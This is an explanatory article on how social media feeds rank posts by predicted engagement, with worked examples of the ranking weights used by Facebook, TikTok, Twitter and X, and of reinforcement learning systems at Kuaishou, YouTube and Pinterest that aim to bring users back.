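# Engagement-driven recommendation on social media: how the feedback loops work and what they do to content and users

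## What a ranked feed is and why platforms rank by engagement

A feed is the scrolling column of posts people see when they open a social media app such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube or X. Software usually picks and orders the posts separately for each user. Engineers call this software a recommender system. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) defines it as an algorithm that decides which items, out of a large set, a user gets to see. Amazon was running a recommender system in the late 1990s and Netflix from 2000, but social media companies made them a key part of their products only in the 2010s, according to *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

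Most of these systems predict engagement, meaning the actions a platform records when a user sees a post, such as likes, comments, shares, clicks and time spent watching. They put the posts that a user seems most likely to engage with at the top of the feed. Much of the public argument about social media, from divisive politics to compulsive scrolling, is about the effects of ranking posts this way.

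### From millions of posts to one screen

No platform can examine every post for every user each time somebody opens the app, so platforms choose posts in stages, using crude, fast methods first and slower, more careful ones later. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) lists four stages. Moderation removes posts that break the platform's rules. Candidate selection picks a manageable number of promising posts from the rest. Ranking then scores each of those for the particular user, and re-ranking adjusts the order, for instance to stop one account from filling the screen.

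X offers an unusually detailed view of the process because it published code for its For You feed in January 2026 and expanded that code in May. According to X's documentation (2026), the system first fetches the user's recent actions, such as likes and replies, and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts from a store of recent posts by those accounts and from a search across everyone else's posts. The search requires a quick way to estimate what might interest the user without analyzing each post in depth.

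The quick way to match posts to a user is to turn both into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and compare the lists. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, standing loosely for football and cookery. A user at (0.9, 0.1) likes football. The system multiplies matching numbers and adds the results, so a post at (0.8, 0.2) gets 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, while a post at (0.1, 0.9) gets 0.18 and is probably dropped. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, which neural networks learn from past behaviour, and nobody labels what each number stands for.

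Next, X's filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted. A transformer, a type of neural network used in chatbots, then estimates how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions on each remaining post, such as liking it, replying to it or blocking its author. The system scores each post with a weighted sum of these estimates, lowers the scores of repeated posts from the same author and keeps the highest scorers. It then makes a last check for deleted posts, spam and violent material. The January release left out the weights and the training data, as the trade publication PPC Land (2026) pointed out, so readers can learn more from it about the order of the steps than about what the feed favours.

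TikTok describes much the same process for its For You feed. After ranking the videos, it replaces any that are too similar to the videos next to them, for example because they use the same sound. It also excludes videos from accounts whose owners are under 16.

Candidate selection gets less public attention than scoring, but it removes more posts. At YouTube, it cuts billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, according to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*. Posts that aren't selected are never scored, so they can't appear in the feed.

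Narayanan says the predictions come down to how similar users engaged with similar posts. If two people watched the same two videos and one then finishes a third, the other is a good candidate to be shown it. These predictions are less accurate than their reputation suggests. Users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok. Recommenders do better in the aggregate, at finding posts that many people or a particular niche will like.

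### Friends, followed accounts and strangers

The simplest feed is chronological. It shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, and requires no prediction. Twitter used something close to this until 2016, with the addition of retweets by those accounts. A chronological feed is a convenient comparison for experiments, since researchers can learn what ranking does by removing it. But it still favors accounts that post constantly, which take up more space, and accounts that already have a wide reach, which tend to gain more. It also works poorly when there are too many posts to read. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it introduced ranking, users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds.

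On early Facebook, users decided whose posts could appear in their feed by adding friends and following pages, and Facebook ranked those posts. Ranking has a real effect on what people see, because most stop scrolling long before the end. In 2010 Facebook's formula, EdgeRank, favoured posts from people the user had recently interacted with, newer posts, and kinds of post that engineers expected to be more engaging, such as photos. Engineers set these preferences by hand, and machine learning later took over.

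TikTok largely dropped that restriction. Its For You feed draws on videos from anyone and picks them based on the viewer's past behaviour, so a user who follows nobody still gets a full feed. The other large platforms have moved the same way. The best figures on this shift come from *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), a competition case won by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The judge found that Americans spend 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% on Instagram looking at content from friends. Most of the rest goes to short videos by strangers. On TikTok, users spend more than 70% of their time in the For You feed.

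Competition from TikTok was one of several causes. The court also described stale friend lists and users who had switched from public posts to private messages, to the point where Instagram staff wrote about running out of friends' posts to show. The change limits how well older research applies to current feeds. A study of Facebook from the mid-2010s mostly measured how the feed ordered posts from friends and followed pages, whereas a study of Instagram now would mostly measure how it selects strangers' videos.

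### Why engagement became the target

The people who run a platform may care about income, satisfied users who come back, and perhaps the state of public debate. These goals don't help a ranking system choose between two videos, because nobody can trace one such choice to its effect months later. Engagement data are more useful because they arrive immediately, for every post, and in enormous quantity. Narayanan gives the example of someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, where videos average 20 seconds and the user skips half of them. That person would watch 180 videos an hour, or about 263,000 over the four years. Including the skipped videos, TikTok would have more than half a million reactions from one person.

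To learn whether users were satisfied, a platform has to ask them, and it gets few answers. YouTube's researchers explained in 2016 that they trained their model on the videos people finished, even though the site also had thumbs-up buttons and surveys, because there were orders of magnitude more viewing records. This made finished videos more convenient to use, but it doesn't show that finishing a video is a better sign that someone valued it.

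Platforms also have a financial reason to rank by engagement. Facebook and Instagram charge most users nothing and sell advertising, and a person who scrolls for longer sees more ads. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 26% more than a year earlier. Over the same period, the number of ads it showed rose by 10% and the average price per ad by 14%, according to Yang Liang's report on the Chinese news site DoNews, *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (2026). Multiplied together, those increases come to about 25%, nearly all of the growth. Better ranking can directly raise the number of ads shown. On an earnings call in July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, credited improved recommendations with a 5% rise in time spent on Facebook and 6% on Instagram in a single quarter, as reported in Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg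 predicts "superintelligence"* (2025). Investors had only his word for the cause, but his choice of figure indicates that the company counts time spent as a measure of success. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) listed its ability to maintain engagement among the risks to its business, along with its reliance on advertising.

Facebook, however, gives up some engagement for revenue by showing ads. When it withheld ads from a small group of users, they spent 7% more time on the platform. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, follows Thorburn and colleagues in holding that no real platform optimises for engagement alone, and that rankings also typically mark down posts that look like clickbait or low-quality news.

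Platforms also differ in the kind of engagement they seek. Edelson (2025), in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, separates feeds designed for active responses, such as comments and shares, from those designed for long, passive watching. Intense experiences tend to end sooner, and Edelson says this is why YouTube, which maximises viewing time, leans towards calmer material. If that is right, the effect of ranking by engagement depends on the kind of engagement, and a result from one platform may not hold on another.

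In every version, engagement is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something that matters but is hard to measure. A restaurant owner might judge whether diners enjoyed their meals by how much food they leave on their plates. This is decent evidence until the owner starts paying the cooks a bonus for clean plates, and they serve portions so small that diners finish them and are still hungry. YouTube had a similar problem. Before 2012 it ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and lurid thumbnails spread across the site. The company switched to expected watch time, which is harder to increase with a thumbnail but is still a proxy.

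### Three feedback loops, and how to read the evidence on them

Three feedback loops make engagement harder to judge as a proxy because they keep changing the conditions in which it is measured. First, the system learns from what users did with the posts it chose to show them, so its past choices shape the data for later ones. Second, the posts people see may change their habits and tastes, and therefore what they engage with next. Third, people who post notice what reaches a large audience and make more of it, which changes the supply of posts the system selects from.

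These loops make it hard to identify causes. If angry posts fill a feed, the ranking may have favoured them or the user may have sought them out, and Narayanan argues that in many such cases both are true. Comparing heavy users with light users does not help much, because people who were already angry about politics may scroll more.

A randomised experiment avoids that problem by assigning people to feeds at random. Researchers might take several thousand volunteers, switch a random half to a chronological feed and leave the others with the ranked one. With enough people, the two halves start out alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so if they later differ by more than luck would explain, the feed is the cause. Companies run such experiments all the time and call them A/B tests. Facebook's group without ads is an example.

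Many of the outcomes that interest researchers, such as well-being or warmth towards a political party, have no natural unit. Researchers therefore often report effects in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average; when the spread is bell-shaped, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of it. The calculation is

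effect = (average in the changed group − average in the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation.

Suppose people rate a rival party from 0 to 100, with an average of 30 and a standard deviation of 20. A change to the feed that raises the average to 32 has an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. With an effect that size, someone at the exact middle of the group would rise to rank above about 54% of it. With an effect of 0.5, they would rank above about 69%. A shift of 0.1 is hard to notice in an individual but might still matter across a country. Because the figure is an average, it could mean that everyone moved slightly or that a few people moved a lot.

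An experiment that replaces a ranked feed with a chronological one immediately changes the posts people see, almost by definition. It may not change what they think or do, which has many other causes. Evidence that ranking shows people more hostile posts therefore doesn't prove that it makes them more hostile, and the posts may have changed even if people's opinions didn't.

Experiments also miss some effects of ranking. Most are short, and results can reverse over time. For example, Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. Most experiments also change the feed for only a small share of users, which gives people who post no reason to change what they make, so the feedback loop between ranking and posters continues. And if ranking has coarsened public debate for everyone, the comparison group experiences that too, so comparing the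 groups will understate the harm or miss it entirely. Narayanan considers some collective effects of this sort impossible to measure by experiment even in theory. A trial of a few weeks that finds no effect on attitudes is good evidence about what happens when one person switches feeds and everyone else doesn't, but much weaker evidence about a platform that had never ranked by engagement.

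## How predicted likes, shares and watch time become a ranking score

People often picture a ranked feed as a popularity contest, with the most-liked posts at the top. Like counts play a part, but the order mostly follows a forecast about one person. A model estimates how likely this user is to like, comment on or share each candidate post, and most large platforms combine the estimates as X does, in a weighted sum. The result is the ranking score:

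score = w(like) × P(like) + w(comment) × P(comment) + w(share) × P(share) + …

or, more compactly, score = Σ wₐ × Pₐ, where the sum runs over every action *a* that the platform predicts. Pₐ is the estimated probability, from 0 to 1, that the user will take the action if the post appears in their feed, and wₐ is the weight of that action. The probabilities differ for every pairing of user and post. People at the company choose the weights, which are mostly the same for everyone.

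A video with a million likes can therefore score close to zero for somebody who never watches that kind of video. Popularity still affects the score, because a model can use the likes a post already has to predict how the next viewer will react. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (Messing, 2023), an early reading of code that Twitter (now X) had just published, reports that existing reactions came to dominate the predictions as a post gathered more of them.

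The score has no unit. Doubling every weight doubles every score but keeps the order the same, so only the ratios between weights affect the ranking.

### Facebook's points for "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would promote "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, between friends and family. He cited research that passively consuming media was worse for well-being than interacting with others. Facebook also had a business motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a 2021 Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, reports that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and that staff feared users might eventually leave.

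Facebook gave each kind of interaction a number of points. A like earned one. An emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry" earned five, as did a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation. A significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The details were open to argument. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, 2022) lists one internal memo on whether sticker-only comments should count for less, and another on keeping bullying and engagement bait out of the metric.

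Points of this kind measure interactions that have already happened, so Facebook had to predict interactions in order to rank posts. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan pieced together the method from the company's public descriptions and from documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked in 2021. The system multiplied the predicted probability of each interaction by its points, added up the results and adjusted the total for how close the user was to the poster.

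Narayanan thinks Facebook added the adjustment for closeness to counteract the model, accepting less engagement in the short term in the hope of more satisfied users later. The model could not measure that later satisfaction. Without this purpose the adjustment looks redundant, since a model that learns from each user's behaviour should already reflect whether that user prefers friends to brands.

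Tests in August 2018 found that time spent on Facebook had fallen, as the company expected, but the decline in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. Engagement fell by one measure and rose by another, so saying that a feed "maximises engagement" means little without naming the actions and their weights.

### A worked example: a photo and a quarrel

This example uses Facebook's 2018 points with invented probabilities and ignores the adjustment for closeness. The system has to choose whether to show a user a holiday photo first or a quarrelsome post about local politics.

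| Predicted action | Points | Holiday photo | Quarrelsome post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 0 × 5 = 0 | 0.04 × 5 = 0.20 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 0.01 × 30 = 0.30 | 0.03 × 30 = 0.90 |
| **Ranking score** | | **0.50** | **1.15** |

The user is four times as likely to like the photo as to like the quarrelsome post, and will probably comment on neither. The quarrelsome post still scores more than twice as high, because its 3% chance of a comment adds 0.90 to its score, while the photo's 20% chance of a like adds only 0.20.

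Suppose Facebook sets the weight of emoji reactions to zero. The quarrelsome post drops to 0.95, still above the photo's 0.50. For the photo to rank first, comments must count for less as well. If a comment is worth *c* points, the photo scores 0.20 + 0.01*c* and the quarrelsome post scores 0.05 + 0.03*c*. The photo ranks first only if 0.02*c* is less than 0.15, so *c* must be below 7.5, a quarter of the 30 points Facebook used.

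Cutting only the comment weight would not lift the photo above the quarrelsome post. With reactions still worth five points, the quarrelsome post scores 0.25 before comments, against 0.20 for the photo, and any positive comment weight widens that gap.

### What Facebook changed

Facebook counted each emoji reaction as five likes because choosing one took an extra step and suggested a stronger feeling. An employee asked whether this would fill the feed with more controversial posts than agreeable ones, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of a Washington Post investigation. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic material or low-quality news.

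Facebook eventually set the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. Nieman Lab doesn't report the size of these changes, and the findings come from Facebook's own staff, but they suggest that the weight had been causing harm without making users more active. In the example above, setting all reactions to zero didn't change the order because the two scores were far apart. But a real feed compares hundreds of posts, many with similar scores, so a small change to one weight can reorder many of them.

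In 2019 Facebook realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the weight of a reshare from 30 to 1.5. Comments kept their high weight, which left them by far the most valuable interaction. Narayanan suspects that this fix backfired too, because divisive posts reliably attract comments, but he had few documents from after mid-2020 to check this against.

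One part of Facebook's score, which staff called "downstream MSI", ranked a post higher if Facebook predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. In early tests, reducing this component for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. According to Hagey and Horwitz, Zuckerberg did not want to extend it to other subjects if doing so reduced engagement. By then, publishers and political parties had told the company that they were changing their posts to suit the 2018 system.

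Facebook also had trouble lowering the rank of posts it considered harmful. It could halve a post's score, which would take the quarrelsome post from 1.15 to 0.575. But some posts scored as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to put them at the top. A sum of a few probabilities with weights of 30 or less can't come near a billion, so some other part of the calculation, perhaps the downstream predictions, must have raised the totals.

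### Putting a value on watch time

Platforms built around video also predict how long somebody will watch. In 2021 The New York Times obtained an internal document in which TikTok's engineers in Beijing explained the ranking to non-technical colleagues, and TikTok confirmed that it was genuine. *What Makes TikTok Tick*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the document's simplified formula:

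score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

The Times did not define the terms, but P probably stands for a predicted probability, E for an expected amount of time and V for the value, or weight, TikTok places on each. V(playtime) would then be the weight given to each second of viewing. The published formula included no numerical values, so outsiders could not work out how many seconds counted as much as a like.

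The Wall Street Journal tried to infer TikTok's priorities that year by running more than 100 automated accounts with assigned interests such as yoga or forestry. From the videos these accounts were shown, its reporters concluded that watch time, repeat viewings and pauses counted most. This evidence is indirect, but it fits the document, in which the company's main goal was to add daily users, chiefly by increasing time spent and retention. TikTok also demoted videos in which creators explicitly asked for likes.

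TikTok's public description of the feed lists more predictions than the leaked formula, including whether a user will skip or finish a video, follow its author or tap its soundtrack. The description gives no weights either.

The way a platform measures watching can change which video ranks higher. Expected watch time, YouTube's measure since 2012, includes the chance of a click, because a video that nobody opens gets zero seconds. Suppose 10% of users click on a video with a lurid thumbnail and leave after 20 seconds on average. Its expected watch time is 0.10 × 20 = 2 seconds. If only 4% click on a video with a duller thumbnail but stay for five minutes, its expected watch time is 0.04 × 300 = 12 seconds. The first video would rank higher by clicks but lower by watch time.

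A platform that ranks videos partly on whether viewers finish them will favour short ones, which are easier to finish. Narayanan suggests this may be one reason clips under 15 seconds still dominated TikTok in 2023, after the app began allowing longer ones.

### Twitter's 2023 weights

When Twitter published its weights in 2023, it was the first major platform to do so, according to Narayanan's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute). Platforms adjust these numbers often, so Twitter kept them separate from the code and had to release them in another file.

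Under the weights that Twitter said were current, a reply was worth 27 likes or 13.5 retweets. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists those weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. Messing put a reply at 27 retweets, but the two figures probably come from different versions of the file. Twitter replaced the weights shortly after the release, explaining that the first set was left over from the time of its former chief executive, Jack Dorsey. Narayanan confirms that the file changed once in those early days.

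Messing traced some of the other supposed weights in circulation to the software that retrieves candidate posts, which is separate from the ranking score.

In the updated list, the largest positive weight, 75, went to the chance that the user would reply and the post's author would then engage with the reply. Negative feedback, such as choosing "not interested", had a weight of −74, and reporting a post had −369. Narayanan welcomed the strong negative weights because they gave users a way to improve their feeds. He also approved of the fact that Twitter did not appear to predict whether a user would pause on a post. He argued that using such predictions would promote trashy material that people can't help staring at.

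After calculating the sum, Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two for people who did not follow them and by four for people who did. A higher score moves a post up the feed, but doubling or quadrupling the score does not do the same to the audience, because the number of extra people a post reaches depends on the post, who sees it and what they do next. Narayanan pointed out that only Twitter could know the real effect, and only if it had run an experiment.

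### X's 2026 weights

X's May 2026 documentation showed that blocks, mutes and reports had negative weights, but it still left out the values of all the weights. X published the values on 13 August, according to a report by Antipov (2026) on the Russian site SecurityLab, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like").

The August code contains about sixty predictions, compared with the 15 listed in May. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose author went through the code with the help of AI, gives some of the weights: 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. A reply therefore counted for ten likes, down from 27 in 2023. The weights are generally the same for everybody, but X raises the reply weight to 20 for original posts when the user and the poster follow each other.

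Each weight is multiplied by the predicted probability that the user will take that action. Suppose a user has a 2% chance of liking a post and a one in 100,000 chance of reporting it. The possible like adds 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 to the score, and the possible report subtracts 0.00001 × 234 = 0.00234. For this user, the possible like matters about four times as much as the possible report. Many people overlooked the probabilities, divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. Actual reports might still affect a post in other ways, such as through moderation or the data from which the model learns.

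According to comments in X's code, the weights partly adjust for differences in how often people take each action. If users like 2% of the posts they see and reply to 0.2%, a reply needs ten times the weight of a like to contribute as much to the average score. A large weight may mean that X especially wants an action, or only that the action is rare.

The same arithmetic applies to time spent looking at a post, which X now predicts. Each predicted second has a weight of 0.004, so it takes 125 seconds to match a certain like. But likes are never certain in advance, and a 1% chance of a like adds 0.005, the same as 1.25 seconds of predicted viewing. The small weight is therefore a poor guide to how much viewing time influences the score. JOPR cautions that the model may scale its predictions in ways that change these comparisons. Even so, the score now includes the kind of signal that Narayanan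 was glad to find missing in 2023.

### After the sum

In the August code, X makes several adjustments after computing the weighted sum, although the company says it has removed most hand-written rules and writes in its documentation that the transformer does "all the heavy lifting".

If a post's negative predictions outweigh its positive ones, X compresses its score into a narrow range just above zero, below the scores of all posts with a positive sum. X may also move one little-seen post from an account with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place, to give new viewers a chance to see it. When an author has several candidate posts, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% and the third 43.75%, and no post keeps less than 25%.

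X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if it comes from an account the user doesn't follow, or if it is a reply or repost from an account the user does follow. Finally, it lowers the scores of posts that closely resemble other high-scoring posts, to make the selection more varied.

These steps can outweigh quite large differences in predicted engagement. If a stranger's post and two original posts from a followed account all have a weighted sum of 1, the followed account's first post stays at 1, the stranger's falls to 0.75 and the followed account's second falls to 0.625. The stranger's post then ranks above the followed account's second post, although the model predicted the same engagement with both.

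Outsiders can check this arithmetic more easily than they can check the live feed. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said people could run the ranking system themselves, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which excerpts a TechCrunch report. Running it would show how the published version behaves, but it wouldn't prove that X's servers use the same version or weights.

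The numbers also go out of date quickly. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's commentary on the code X released in early December 2026, puts the weight of a like at 0.708 and that of "not interested" at −55.72, compared with 0.5 and −43.2 in August. The weight of a like grew by 42% and the penalty for "not interested" by 29%, so the penalty fell from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times.

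The December code also has labels for posts that appear to fish for replies, shares or clicks. X says that predicted replies to a post with the reply label no longer add to its score. Mick thought this rule was probably in force but could not confirm it, because the public code lacks the final switch that would apply it.

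## When ranking is reinforcement learning, and what that changes

At X, people choose the weights and a model predicts what one user will do with one post. The calculation doesn't include whether the user will come back tomorrow. People often call such a feed reinforcement learning because it learns from behaviour, but they use the name for three different methods, and only one of them can accept less viewing today to make a visit tomorrow more likely.

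### Prediction, bandits and full reinforcement learning

The simplest method is to predict reactions from logs. Engineers collect records of the posts users saw and what they did next, train a model to predict the reaction, and rank new posts by its predictions. Each record contains the user's actual reaction, and training moves the model's prediction closer to it.

A bandit algorithm also experiments. It is named after the "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of machines must choose between the one that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. Suppose 1,500 of an old video's 10,000 viewers liked it (15%), and one of a new video's ten viewers did (10%). Ranking the videos by these percentages favours the old one and may never reveal that 30% of people would like the new one. A bandit shows the new video a little more often to learn how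 many people like it. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018), a paper by Google engineers about YouTube, says bandits have worked well for news recommendations and display advertising.

A bandit still treats each decision as separate, as if what it shows a user now had no effect on the situation it will face next. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) describes a bandit as reinforcement learning with a single step.

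Full reinforcement learning drops that assumption. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) applies the standard terms of reinforcement learning to a feed. The state is what the system has recorded about the user, such as clicks in each category over the last hour, six hours and day. The action is the post or batch of posts the system shows. The reward is a number that engineers compute from the user's response, usually from clicks, likes or viewing time. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. Each action changes the state, and the system then applies the policy to the new state.

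Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward three steps away counts for 0.9³, or about 73% of its value. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

### Why the horizon matters

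Suppose a feed can follow one of two policies. Under policy A, the user watches for 10 minutes and has a 60% chance of returning for another session. Under policy B, the user watches for 8 minutes and has an 80% chance of returning. The figures are the same for every session, and a user who fails to return never comes back later.

A one-step learner compares 10 minutes with 8 and picks A. A long-horizon learner also counts later sessions. Under A, the first session brings 10 minutes, the second an expected 6, the third 3.6, and so on, for a total of 10 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 25 minutes. Under B, the total is 8 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 40 minutes, so the long-horizon learner picks B.

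If the discount factor applies once per session, the total becomes minutes ÷ (1 − γ × chance of return).

| Discount factor | Option A | Option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | A |
| 0.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 | A |
| 0.95 | 23.3 | 33.3 | B |
| 1 | 25.0 | 40.0 | B |

The choice switches at γ = 0.625. Two companies with the same data and the same measure of success could therefore show people different videos if one sets γ below that value and the other sets it above.

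The example gives the chances that a user will return, but a real platform has to estimate them. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) explain why this is hard at Pinterest, an app for saving and sharing images. Returns are rarer than clicks, happen later, and depend only partly on what the feed showed. The engineers tried to use one day's behaviour to predict which occasional users would become regular ones over the next two weeks. Given one user who became regular and one who didn't, their model would pick the one who did 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

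### How Kuaishou trains its feed to bring people back

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a long-horizon learner that the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou had fully launched. The system is called RLUR, for Reinforcement Learning for User Retention.

A session starts when somebody opens the app. Each time the app needs more videos, RLUR receives the state, which includes the user's age, gender and location, statistics on past behaviour, the videos from the last three requests with the user's responses, and details of the candidate videos. For each candidate, eight models predict the user's watch time, short views, long views, likes, follows, forwards, comments and visits to the poster's page.

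RLUR's action is a set of eight weights, one for each prediction, each between 0 and 4. The app then ranks the candidates by a weighted sum, as X and Facebook do, and shows the top six. Unlike those platforms, RLUR chooses new weights for every request, drawing them at random from a range around its best estimate so that it keeps trying slightly different mixtures.

A session ends when the user leaves. When the user next opens the app, RLUR receives the time elapsed since the last request of the previous session, and it is trained to minimize the total of these gaps. The discount factor is 0.95 from one session to the next, but 1 within a session. If 0.95 applied at every request, a gap 30 requests away would count for only 21% of its value, and the user's return time would have little influence on training for the early requests in a long session.

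A neural network called a critic estimates the total of future gaps from the current state and weights. Another network, called an actor, adjusts the weights to lower that estimate. One delayed number per session gives the system very little to learn from, so Kuaishou added a second critic that estimates future watch time and interactions, plus a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The actor counts both critics' estimates equally. RLUR therefore trains on time spent and interactions as well as on quick returns, although its stated objective is only quick returns.

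Weekends and news events also affect when people open an app. To reduce this noise, RLUR compares the actual time between visits with a predicted one. It also trains separate policies for heavy and light users, because heavy users return quickly anyway and would otherwise dominate the training.

The engineers first tested RLUR on simulated users built from a public dataset of short-video viewing. With a stripped-down version that considered only the next return, these users came back after 2.001 days on average. Raising that version's discount factor from 0 to 0.9, so that it also considered later returns, cut the average to 1.961 days. Nothing else changed between these two versions, so the difference of about 2% is the effect of looking further ahead. The full system cut the average to 1.892 days.

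In the live test, Kuaishou randomly assigned users to RLUR or to an automated search method that platforms commonly use to tune ranking weights. After about 100 days, RLUR's users opened the app 0.45% more often, and the number of daily users was 0.2% higher. Next-day retention was 0.053% higher, and seventh-day retention was 0.063% higher.

These gains are small as percentages, but on a large platform they can mean many people. Kuaishou reported 400 million daily users in 2025, and 0.2% of that is 800,000. Cai and colleagues say that on short-video platforms a 0.1% rise in daily users, or a 0.01% rise in retention, is already statistically significant. With so many users, chance differences between the groups almost cancel out. Statistical significance means only that the company can detect a gain, not that the gain matters much. The live test compared two complete methods, so it doesn't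 show how much of the gain came from looking further ahead.

A platform can use reinforcement learning to maximise something other than retention. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier Kuaishou system that maximised watch time over a whole session while keeping shares, downloads and comments at acceptable levels. Its designers made watch time the main goal partly because every view produces some watch time, whereas dozens of views may pass without a comment. They also wrote that watch time reflects attention, the scarce resource companies compete for.

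### YouTube's system and the newer deployments

YouTube was using reinforcement learning some years before RLUR. Chen and colleagues adapted REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes an action more likely when high rewards follow it, to choose among millions of videos. A recommended video earned zero if nobody clicked it, and the total reward for a recommendation covered the next 4 to 10 hours. The system was one of many that supplied candidate videos, and a separate model set their final order.

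Most of the new policy's training data came from other recommenders, so the engineers weighted each record by how much more or less likely the new policy was to make the same choice. If the other recommenders chose a video 1% of the time and the new policy would choose it 3% of the time, each record of that choice got a weight of three. The engineers capped the weight at about 20 to keep a few heavily weighted records from dominating the training. Raising the cap to about 148 cut viewing time by 0.52%.

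Live tests showed modest gains in viewing time. Training on data from deliberate exploration raised it by 0.07%, and adjusting the method for pages that show several videos at once by 0.85%. The models in each comparison used the same reward, so these tests don't show whether a horizon of several hours beats a shorter one.

YouTube also pursues long-term goals with other methods. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, 2024) describes a system designed to improve long-term satisfaction by combining short-term predictions. The paper lists two standard reinforcement learning techniques as possible future additions, so a long-term aim doesn't show that a company uses the full method. Pinterest's engineers similarly looked for behaviour within a session that tends to come before a user's return, such as saving images or exploring related ones, and trained ordinary ranking models to favour posts that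 lead to it. They report better retention in live tests.

The newest deployments borrow techniques from chatbots. *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced Kuaishou's separate stages of candidate selection and ranking with one model that generates recommendations directly. The *OneRec Technical Report* (Kuaishou's OneRec team, 2025) describes a version in which each video has a three-token code, and the model produces the tokens one at a time, much as a chatbot produces words. By June 2025 the system handled about a quarter of requests on Kuaishou and its companion app, Kuaishou Lite. It raised time spent by 0.54% on Kuaishou and 1.24% on Kuaishou Lite.

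For a sample of 1% of users, OneRec generates 512 videos each, and a second model, called a reward model, scores every video for that user. Training then compares each score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (video's score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The model becomes more likely to recommend videos with a positive advantage and less likely to recommend those with a negative one. If four videos score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The algorithm is reinforcement learning, but each score concerns a single video. The model learns to produce the sequence of three tokens that make up that video's code, and the reward does not depend on the user's next visit. In the terms used above, OneRec is closer to a bandit than to RLUR.

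A reward model can also be wrong, and training may then favor videos that the model scores higher than the user would, a problem engineers call reward hacking. To reduce it, the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) tries basing rewards on what users actually did. It compares how long a user played a video with how long the same user had played videos of similar length. Videos in roughly the top quarter of a training batch count as +1, those the user marked with "dislike" count as −1, and the rest count as zero. The comparison keeps long videos from scoring higher just because they last longer.

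Compared with the first OneRec, rewards from the reward model increased time in the main Kuaishou app by 0.27%, and rewards based on playing time increased it by 0.30%. Comments rose by 15.5% with the reward model, which combined many kinds of response, but by only 0.9% with playing time. Using real behaviour avoids errors in the reward model, but playing time is still a proxy for what people value.

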